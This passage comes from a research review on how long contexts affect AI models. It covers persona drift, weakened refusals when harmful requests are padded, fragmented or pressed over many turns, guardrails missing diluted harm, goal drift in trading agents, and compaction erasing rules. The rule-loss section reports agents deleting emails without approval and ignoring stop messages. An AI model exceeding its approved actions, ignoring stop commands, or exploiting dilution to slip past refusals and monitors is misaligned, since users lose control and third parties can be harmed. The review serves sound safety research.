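Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted 15 turns at most. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used real coding sessions of hundreds or thousands of steps. Volunteers donated 57 sessions, mostly of software work with the coding agents Claude Code or Codex CLI. The session used to compare models had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

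The researchers copied the context at several points in a session and questioned a model on the copy, so the questions could not affect the session. Their main test has five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scores the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that begins by disclaiming personal preferences gets a 3, and one that simply picks Python gets a 0. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text as long as the session, minus the average score after the real session.

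Of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. A few of them show how much the models differed:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Llama and Opus 4.1 both have a gap near zero, but for different reasons. Llama kept giving reserved answers after the real session, while Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Gaps in later tests of newer models varied just as widely, at 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

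To find out when drift begins, Ding and colleagues sampled the early part of the long session more densely for four Claude models. The table gives the gap at some of those steps, and most figures have an uncertainty of about ±0.4.

| Step | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
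| 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

An effect that is already present at step 1 can't be caused by a long run. In the three models that drifted, most of the change had appeared by step 25. Across all 57 sessions, the gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Most of these measurements used a limited stretch of context, which could have hidden a build-up, but a rerun with the full context showed the same flat pattern. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had nearly the same effect as the real session, so the models seem to have responded more to the kind of text in the context than to the particular history.

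Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.02. But Sonnet 5's whole gap was only about 0.17 on these sessions, so the interval excludes a full reset and still allows a cut of nearly half. (Whether compaction preserves an agent's rules is a separate matter.)

The size of the effect also depends on which model scores it. The average gap for Sonnet 5 ranged from 0.17 to −0.12 across five judge models, so their scores did not agree on whether it had drifted. All five scored Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Counts of hedging phrases and other text features, which need no judge, also distinguished answers given after real sessions from those given after filler.

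Some of the change caused practical problems. When the instructions asked for a single command with no introduction, four older Claude models broke the format 18 to 53 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler. In Sonnet 4.6, the only model tested on this, the effect disappeared when the instructions specified the exact output, such as "yes" or "no". When three models, including Sonnet 4.6, continued the coding task itself, the real session helped them choose the right details for their next tool call, probably because it contained the file names and error messages they needed.

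### Why the studies disagree about coding

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the assistant character, while Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The choice of models can't fully explain this difference, because both studies tested Qwen 3 32B. In Ding and colleagues' study, its gap was positive in all 57 sessions and averaged 0.47.

The timing of the measurement probably explains more. Lu and colleagues recorded the model's state while it was answering questions about code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself, and Lu and colleagues found that questions about a model's inner life are one cause of drift. A model could therefore stay close to its default character throughout a coding task and still answer a personal question differently afterwards. The coding session must also have an effect, because the model gave more reserved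 answers to the same questions after filler text.

The two measures also respond differently to the same intervention. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. Its position recovered, but its score on the five questions got slightly worse. They tried this at only one layer, so a different setting might improve the score. Still, a model's position on the axis evidently doesn't determine how it answers these questions.

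In the 23-model comparison, every model was also reading a session Claude had written. The models may have picked up Claude's more personal style from those thousands of words, and might not drift in sessions of their own. Li and colleagues' chatbots similarly took on their partner's instructions. Sessions from Claude Code produced about twice as much drift as those from Codex CLI in the same model, which fits this explanation, although the two groups of sessions differ in other ways. Ding and colleagues did not test all 23 models on their own sessions.

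A stated preference for Python may not be a departure from the assistant character. After hours of shared debugging, a more personal answer may be a reasonable change of tone, unless the developer has decided that the model should never express preferences. The models still gave nearly normal answers to questions such as "Who are you?" and "Are you a person?", so the benchmark is better evidence of a change in style than in identity. It also doesn't test whether the models became more willing to do harm.

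### When models talk to each other

When another model takes the user's place, no person is there to bring the conversation back to an ordinary task. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the report's finding that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Researchers call this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, where an attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's enthusiasm. The studies with users mostly did not find this kind of build-up.

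Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, both between copies of one model and between different models. They then represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Conversations between copies began in much the same region, but each model's conversations moved to a separate area. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

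Their test for whether these areas are separate is too lenient. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But two models with identically distributed replies would score 2, because each model's own replies also differ from one another. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The experiments also don't test whether a conversation returns to its area after something disturbs it, so the areas could just reflect each model's style.

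In debates between different models, GPT-4.1 nano was influenced more by its partners than Claude Haiku 4.5 was. On a scale where 0 means that a model ended where it would with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it ended where its partner would, Haiku averaged 0.27 and nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Some models' opinions moved towards neutral and one model kept an extreme position throughout, but copies of the same model did not push each other to greater extremes.

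Models in conversation with each other can also drift because they confuse who wrote what. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) generates conversations between a simulated client and an adviser. It stores each message under its author's name and, before each reply, relabels the messages as "self" or "partner" from the point of view of the model about to write. In a comparison of 150 conversations per method, this reduced drift in three models and eliminated echoing, in which one model gradually starts to mirror the other. Drift that disappears when the labels change is caused by the software around the model rather than by the length of the conversation.

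### Reminding a model of its role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to keep a model in an assigned role. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The study included 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

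Some conversations had reminders at fixed times, and others had them only when the rating had moved by more than about 4 points. The reminder was either the full role description or two sentences telling the model to remember its role. In another version, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote an instruction about the behaviours that had changed.

| Reminder | Timing | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
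|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviours | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could begin to have an effect. About 8 of the 20 points lost without reminders were lost by turn 8, so even an 87% reduction after that leaves a clear drop.

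Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear advantage over a fixed schedule, and it triggered more standard reminders, with a median of four or five per conversation compared with three. The reminder's content mattered more than its timing. However, the behaviour-specific instructions drew on the same 18 items that the judges scored, so part of their advantage may come from targeting those items directly. A falling rating may also partly reflect a change of subject, because a real student with ADHD wouldn't show the same number of symptoms in every four turns of a chat.

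Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, and its effect faded quickly. When reminders came at fixed times, the rating stayed about level across intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across those without one. Leins and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory, and the 5-point drop includes the steep early decline.

Reminders can restore the assistant character too. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange telling the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted command. With Claude Sonnet 5, they compared this with unrelated exchanges of the same shape:

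| Text inserted | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Identity reminder with example | 2.91 |
| Identity reminder given twice, no example | 2.99 |

Even an exchange about unit conversions raised the score, so part of the effect comes from any short, orderly interruption. The rest is less impressive because the reminder comes close to giving the model the answer that the judge scores highly. Scores were still near the maximum 100 messages after the reminder, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. A developer who wanted the model to stay reserved about its preferences could use the reminder as it is. Researchers would have to test behaviour that the reminder doesn't mention to find out whether it also protects the rest of the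 assistant character.

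## Refusal and safety judgement in long contexts

Researchers can test whether a long context makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests by keeping a harmful request the same, adding other text to the context and checking whether the model still refuses. Compaction can't delete a trained behaviour such as refusal, but dilution could weaken it.

Suppose an agent refuses to post threats against a named person but doesn't refuse when the same request comes with 100,000 tokens of a novel. Several things could have changed, and each needs a different check.

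| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The request has less influence on the decision (dilution) | Unrelated text changes the decision more than the same amount of relevant text does |
| The harm is spread over distant passages | The model refuses the same aim at the same length when one passage states it outright |
| The model has become less able to do anything | The model also fails at harmless tasks of the same length |

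### Padding a harmful request

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 44 harmful tasks, in categories such as fraud and disinformation, and on harmless tasks for comparison. The agents used simulated tools, and each task came with step-by-step instructions so that planning ability would matter little. The researchers added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks.

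The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near its context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable, but tested only up to 10,000 tokens |

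(Grok has two final figures because the paper's abstract gives about 10%, while its main text describes the rate as half the original.)

Grok's scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens it refused less often, but this didn't mean more harm, because the model could no longer complete even a harmless task. The drop in refusals is therefore not clear evidence of weakened safety training.

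GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, but the model didn't necessarily become more careful. Its success on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from 95% to 60%. Lost ability and extra refusals could together account for the whole drop, since multiplying the two reductions (0.5 × 0.63) gives about a third. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filters run by the companies that host the models could also have contributed.

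The effect depended on the kind of padding and its position, as well as total length. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, which the model could confuse with its own. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok lost ability more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to where the model began to act.

Some agents also made one or more tool calls before refusing. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but they became relatively more common for Grok as the context grew. An agent that gathers private information and then declines to publish it may already have done some harm.

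### Aims the model has to infer

The padding experiments kept each harmful request in one piece, but Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split requests up in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They wrote four versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One stated the request outright. The others divided it into two complementary fragments, three fragments that the model had to connect in order, or four fragments with a link that the model had to infer. The researchers scattered the fragments through text from old books and asked the model to describe the complete procedure.

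The table shows how often 15 models gave a safe response, on average.

| Added text | Stated outright | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Most of the gap between stated and inferred requests existed before the researchers added any text. Splitting the requests lowered the rate of safe responses from 100% to 55%, averaged over the three fragmented versions, and extending the context to 64,000 tokens lowered it to 42%. The splitting may also have made the requests sound milder, so the need to infer the aim might not explain the whole 45-point gap.

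A response counted as unsafe only if another model gave it the top score for fulfilling the harmful request, so confused and incomplete answers counted as safe. A model that lost ability in long contexts would therefore have appeared to become safer. Fu and colleagues checked for this by splitting harmless requests into fragments in the same way. GPT-oss-20b combined these fragments correctly at least 95% of the time at every length, while its rate of safe responses to fragmented harmful requests fell from 89% to 48%. The model could evidently still combine the fragments, but it often didn't refuse the harmful request they formed.

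The same check suggests that some of GPT-oss-20b's 99% safety on stated harmful requests could come from overlooking the request. At 64,000 tokens, the model carried out only 75% of harmless requests that appeared in a single passage, compared with 95% when there was no added text.

More reasoning helped considerably. The researchers varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b and measured its safe responses to fragmented requests:

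| Reasoning effort | No added text | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

The added text lowered safety by 60 points at low effort but by 29 at high effort. The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests why. At 16,000 tokens and low effort, it failed to recognise the harm in 73% of cases, compared with 13% at high effort. It also complied while giving a warning less often, in 10% of cases instead of 20%. The improvement at high effort came with reasoning about 12 times as long.

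After extra safety training, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe responses to 82% and 55% of fragmented requests, up from 34% for the original. But they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts on a separate test, compared with 1.6% for the original.

### Systems that check text and trajectories

Developers often use a second model, called a guardrail, to label text as safe or unsafe. It faces the same difficulty as the model it checks, because a few harmful lines may sit among thousands of harmless ones. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid safe and unsafe passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations on texts of 256 to 32,768 words. As the texts grew longer, detection of unsafe passages fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while recognition of safe ones barely changed. Detection fell from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B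 and from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard-7B.

The study also includes a control that the padding experiments lacked. In some tests, the researchers reached the same length by repeating the unsafe passage instead of adding harmless text. Detection fell from 85% to 68% with repetition and from 76% to 25% with harmless text around the passage. This is strong evidence that dilution was the main cause. However, the control probably understates the effect of length, since each repetition gives the guardrail another chance to detect the harm.

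Measurements of attention in six guardrails support this explanation. The share of attention on the unsafe passage fell three- to fivefold as the text grew 128-fold. The passage still received more attention than its length alone would predict, but not enough to prevent the loss in detection. Removing all the harmless text raised detection from 48% to 70%. Strengthening attention to the passage eightfold in a small set of attention heads raised detection by only 6 percentage points, so weaker attention in those heads explains only part of the loss.

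One remedy is to split the text into chunks and check each separately, so that a harmful passage makes up a larger share of the guardrail's input. Chen, Wu and Hu found that this improved average results by 22%. But chunking can't help when the harm comes from a combination of steps in different chunks.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways evidence can be hard to find in an agent's trajectory. It can be sparse, as when a museum's agent sends donors' addresses to an outsider at one step out of 900. It can be delayed, as when the agent gives an account extra permissions at step 12 and someone misuses them at step 800. Or it can be compositional. Exporting the donor list, compressing a file and uploading a backup may each be routine, but together they may amount to theft.

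Their detector, also called TRACE, uses one model to condense the whole trajectory into 16 learned vectors. A second model reads these vectors alongside the original text and classifies the trajectory as safe or unsafe. A rival system, MAGE, keeps a short written memory and updates it during the run, so it must select what to store before it is clear which details will matter.

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of length using contexts that ranged from no text to more than 8,000 words. As the contexts grew, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% and MAGE's from 78% to 55%, while an ordinary fine-tuned detector ended below 50%. However, the researchers sorted the paragraphs from most to least relevant, so longer versions added less and less relevant text. The test therefore measures the effect of dilution, not of delayed or scattered evidence. It also didn't use real agent runs.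 R-Judge, another benchmark they used, does contain agent records, but these average only two or three turns.

TRACE improved accuracy over strong alternatives on all three agent benchmarks, by up to 12.6 points. But it reads a complete trajectory, so it can identify a harmful run but can't stop it. MAGE can monitor a run in progress, and this ability may justify some loss of accuracy when actions are irreversible.

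### Persistent users and gradual distress

Unlike unrelated padding, added turns can also put pressure on the model. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each tested model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. On average, 96% of first replies were safe, compared with 49% of sixth replies and about 30% of 51st replies. Conversations continued after an unsafe reply, so the later averages weren't limited to runs that had stayed safe.

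Llama Guard 4, the guardrail used for scoring, generally rated the simulated user's messages as less harmful over time, but the safety of the model's replies didn't recover. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the earlier conversation affects the replies, perhaps because the model continues from its own concessions. They also warn that a mild follow-up can still pursue the original aim. The true share of safe replies could be lower than reported, since Llama Guard 4 detected only 56% of unsafe 256-word samples in the *LongGuard* tests.

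Signs of danger can also be spread across a conversation when the user has no hostile intent. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six widely used models in more than 7,400 conversations, presenting the same signs of distress either all at once or gradually. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met the study's standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs appeared together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out, a smaller gap than other models had. Much as with fragmented requests, models that respond well to an explicit sign of danger can miss the danger when they have to infer it from scattered signs.

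In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI gave no failure rate and didn't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of what users say along the way.

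A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The results on reasoning effort suggest that this could help. By October, OpenAI had built a test set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them, but it doesn't give the conversations' lengths.

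In May 2026, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to recognise risk that emerges gradually. It also introduced safety summaries, short temporary notes about serious concerns from earlier conversations. These could counter dilution by giving the model the relevant facts without the surrounding chat. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations "improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. From a starting rate of 40%, for example, a 50% improvement could mean a rise to 60%, or to 90% if it means percentage points. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

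### Direction and size

Longer contexts usually make safety judgement worse on average, but the average is a poor guide to any one model. The table gives some of the individual results behind Fu and colleagues' averages, combining the three fragmented versions.

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
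| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 19% | 22% |

With 64,000 tokens of added text, 12 of the 15 models gave a lower share of safe responses than with none, one hardly changed, and two improved by at least 14 points. Those two increases may not reflect better judgement, because a response also counts as safe if the model fails to assemble a harmful answer.

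Length had much less effect on stated requests, with an average loss of 5 points. But Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55%, so a model that does well on short prompts may still fail to refuse a stated request in a long context.

The losses don't grow in proportion to length either. For fragmented requests, the average loss was 13 points, 12 of which had occurred by 16,000 tokens. With persistent users, the share of safe replies fell by 47 points between the first and sixth replies and by another 19 over the next 45. Developers therefore can't extrapolate linearly from a short stretch to a million tokens. The studies also measure safety differently, using criteria such as refusals, unfulfilled requests and a guardrail's labels, so their percentages can't be combined into one rate of decline.

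## How agents lose assigned goals and rules

Training builds refusal into a model's weights, but an agent's goal and rules for a particular job usually exist only as text in the context. Later text can outweigh them, the agent's own earlier actions can set a contrary example, and compaction can delete them.

### Drift by action and by inaction

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from the goal in its instructions during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulation where an agent invests a fund's money. An agent drifts by action if it buys the wrong shares or hoards money it should invest. It drifts by inaction if it keeps shares that its goal requires it to sell.

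Let $\varphi$ be the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, and $\psi$ the share of its final portfolio that it should have sold. The scores compare a test run with a baseline run of the same model under no competing pressure:

$$D_{\text{action}}=\max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{base}}-\varphi_{\text{test}}),\qquad D_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\ \psi_{\text{test}}-\psi_{\text{base}}).$$

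In one published transcript, an agent that was supposed to minimise emissions put half of its $21 million budget into low-emission companies. It tried to put the rest into two oil companies, but their shares were unavailable. High-emission shares it had bought earlier still made up about 55% of its portfolio. Measured against a perfect baseline, that quarter alone would score 0.5 for action and 0.55 for inaction.

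Both scores count movement in the right direction as zero, so random variation raises the average. If test runs fall 0.1 below the baseline half the time and 0.1 above it the other half, the average drift score is 0.05 even though there is no overall drift.

Several other changes can look like goal drift. The table shows how they might appear in the museum's agent, which must ask the registrar before deleting a duplicate entry.

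| Behaviour at step 700 | Explanation |
|---|---|
| It sorts entries by material instead of date to find duplicates faster | A changed plan for the same goal |
| It removes only duplicates but no longer asks the registrar | A forgotten rule |
| It deletes entries for minor objects, as it has since step 1 | A goal misread from the start |
| It deletes entries for minor objects, after hundreds of steps of removing only duplicates | Goal drift |

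*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also distinguishes between a goal that is missing from the later context and one that is still there but no longer linked to the right object. In the second case, the museum's agent might remember that it needs approval but apply the registrar's approval for one lamp to another.

### A trading agent under pressure

In the simulation, each step is one financial quarter. The agent sees news and share forecasts, and uses tools to check emissions and trade shares. Its goal is either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and it can't do both because the fast-growing companies are the polluting ones. News stories and emails from investors and staff push it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs per setting.

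When the prompt only named the goal, scores for drift by action reached 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift. The scores from the weaker prompt are hard to interpret because every baseline run used the stronger wording, so an agent that balanced profit against pollution from the first quarter would also count as drifting.

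With the profit goal and the weaker prompt, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which alignment training teaches. Trained values may therefore have contributed to these agents' drift from their assigned goal.

In a harder test, the agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, a phase that lasted up to 64 steps. It then had to notice for itself that the fund had reached this target, sell its polluting shares and minimise emissions. This tests, on a small scale, the worry that an AI system will come to treat a means, such as making money, as its real goal.

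| Model | Tokens in 64 steps | Drift after the temporary goal, without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86,000 | None by action and very little by inaction |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 115,000 | Almost none by action, but more by inaction as the first phase grew |
| GPT-4o | 92,000 | More than Haiku on both measures after 32 and 64 steps |
| GPT-4o mini | 70,000 | Substantial after only 16 steps |

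Adding pressure increased the drift, but Sonnet still never drifted by action in its 240 runs, some of which exceeded 100,000 tokens. Across the models, drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. Agents were more likely to leave old investments in place than to make new bad ones.

When asked at the end what their goal was, the models that had drifted further also misstated it more often. Without pressure, they almost always described a mixture of the two goals.

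### Distance from the instruction or imitation

Drift after a long first phase could come from the amount of text between the instruction and the decision, or from the agent copying its own earlier actions. To test the effect of length, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower for every model, except for Haiku's drift by inaction. But a repeated token may be easier to ignore than real text, so this test doesn't rule out length as a cause.

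To test whether imitation causes drift, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern in their context, much as in self-conditioning. But an agent that writes nonsense can't call its tools, and the scoring treats that as maximum drift, so the test measures a loss of ability as well as a change of goal. Most of the correlations between the drift scores in this test and the original scores were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

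They also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Sonnet drifted by action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either. In the original test, each model's 20 runs at a given length started from the same first phase, so a quirk in that history could affect them all.

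### Taking over another agent's drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. GPT-4o mini drifted again over 30 quarters of pressure against a profit goal, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 quarters and gave its history to a newer model for ten more. Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but still drifted by inaction, because they kept the old shares.

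Forgetting can't fully explain the drift, because the goal was still in the system prompt and many of the models could state it. Differences in how often models obey the system prompt don't explain it either. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift.

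Imitation is a more likely cause, but the new model inherited a portfolio as well as a history. The drift score depends on current holdings, so the new model started with a bad score and had to sell shares to improve it. GPT-5-mini sold shares reliably only when the prompt stated that its budget included shares it already held. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from uncertainty about what to do with inherited shares. Researchers could separate these causes by giving the new model the history with a corrected portfolio, or the portfolio without the history.

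In a second simulation, the agent sorted a queue of hospital patients, and most models recovered fully from GPT-4o mini's drift. This fits the explanation, since re-sorting a queue is easier than unwinding a portfolio, but the task was also simpler in other ways. The main handover test used only one run in which GPT-4o mini drifted, so a different run could change the ranking of models.

### How compaction removes a rule

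Compaction can remove an instruction even when nothing competes with it. When the number of tokens in the context approaches a limit, often 90% to 95% of the window, the harness has a model summarise the work so far. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next summary draws on this one, so it may also lack any instruction this one left out.

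A summary for the museum's agent might list 300 pairs compared, 41 duplicates found and the next entry to check. The agent needs nothing else to carry on, but the summary doesn't mention the registrar.

OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, reportedly lost an instruction in this way in February 2026. According to the post that Simon Willison reproduces, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue said the much larger real inbox triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

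The explanation is Yue's own, and the news reports confirm only that Yue gave it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as unsure whether an old instruction to "be proactive" had also remained in the agent's files. The agent also ignored several messages telling it to stop. Compaction doesn't explain this, because those messages were new.

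Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a simulated inbox. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user said only something like "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. The summary kept the approval instruction in 25 sessions, and 2 of those led to unapproved deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75.

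Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13. In one case, the summary had dropped the rule and also turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails. Restating the rule would not correct that goal, which may be why the number did not fall to zero.

### Rules lost over repeated summaries

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a broader test with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each session stated a rule, continued with ordinary work and then asked for something the rule prohibited. A program checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when the rule was never stated.

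At least for GLM-5.1, the violations came from omitting the rule from the summary, not from the length of the history. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out. It never did so when the rule was put back into the same summary, or when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens.

The method of compaction also made a difference:

| Method | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
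| Delete the oldest text | 38% |
| Summarise in stages | 36% |
| Summarise all at once | 26% |
| Keep the oldest turn and the most recent text | 0% |
| Any of these, with the rule pinned | 0% |

Keeping the oldest turn worked because that turn contained the rule. It would not protect a rule that the user added halfway through. (Pinning, covered below, reinserts the rule after every compaction.)

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, out of 15 runs per combination.

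| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Averaged over the acting models, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, it ranged from 29% when Claude acted to 55% when DeepSeek did. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent. This is a little too strong, because the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the acting model. But a developer who tests only the acting model could easily miss the larger source of risk.

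Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. If each round carried the same 30% risk as the single compaction in the main test, the total would be $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, so the rise looks much like an exposure effect in which each compaction is another chance to lose the rule. The comparison is rough because 78% is well above the 47% violation rate without any rule in the main test, so the repeated test probably used a different mix of tasks or models.

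Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which makes losses more likely. The share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23% when the limit was cut from 300 words to 15. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used ordinary summaries in long programming tasks. The agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints.

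Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. With the earliest compaction setting, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, so they probably account for most of the later summaries. Part of the rise in omissions over time could therefore come from this change in the mix of models rather than from further losses within a run.

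### Why local rules disappear first

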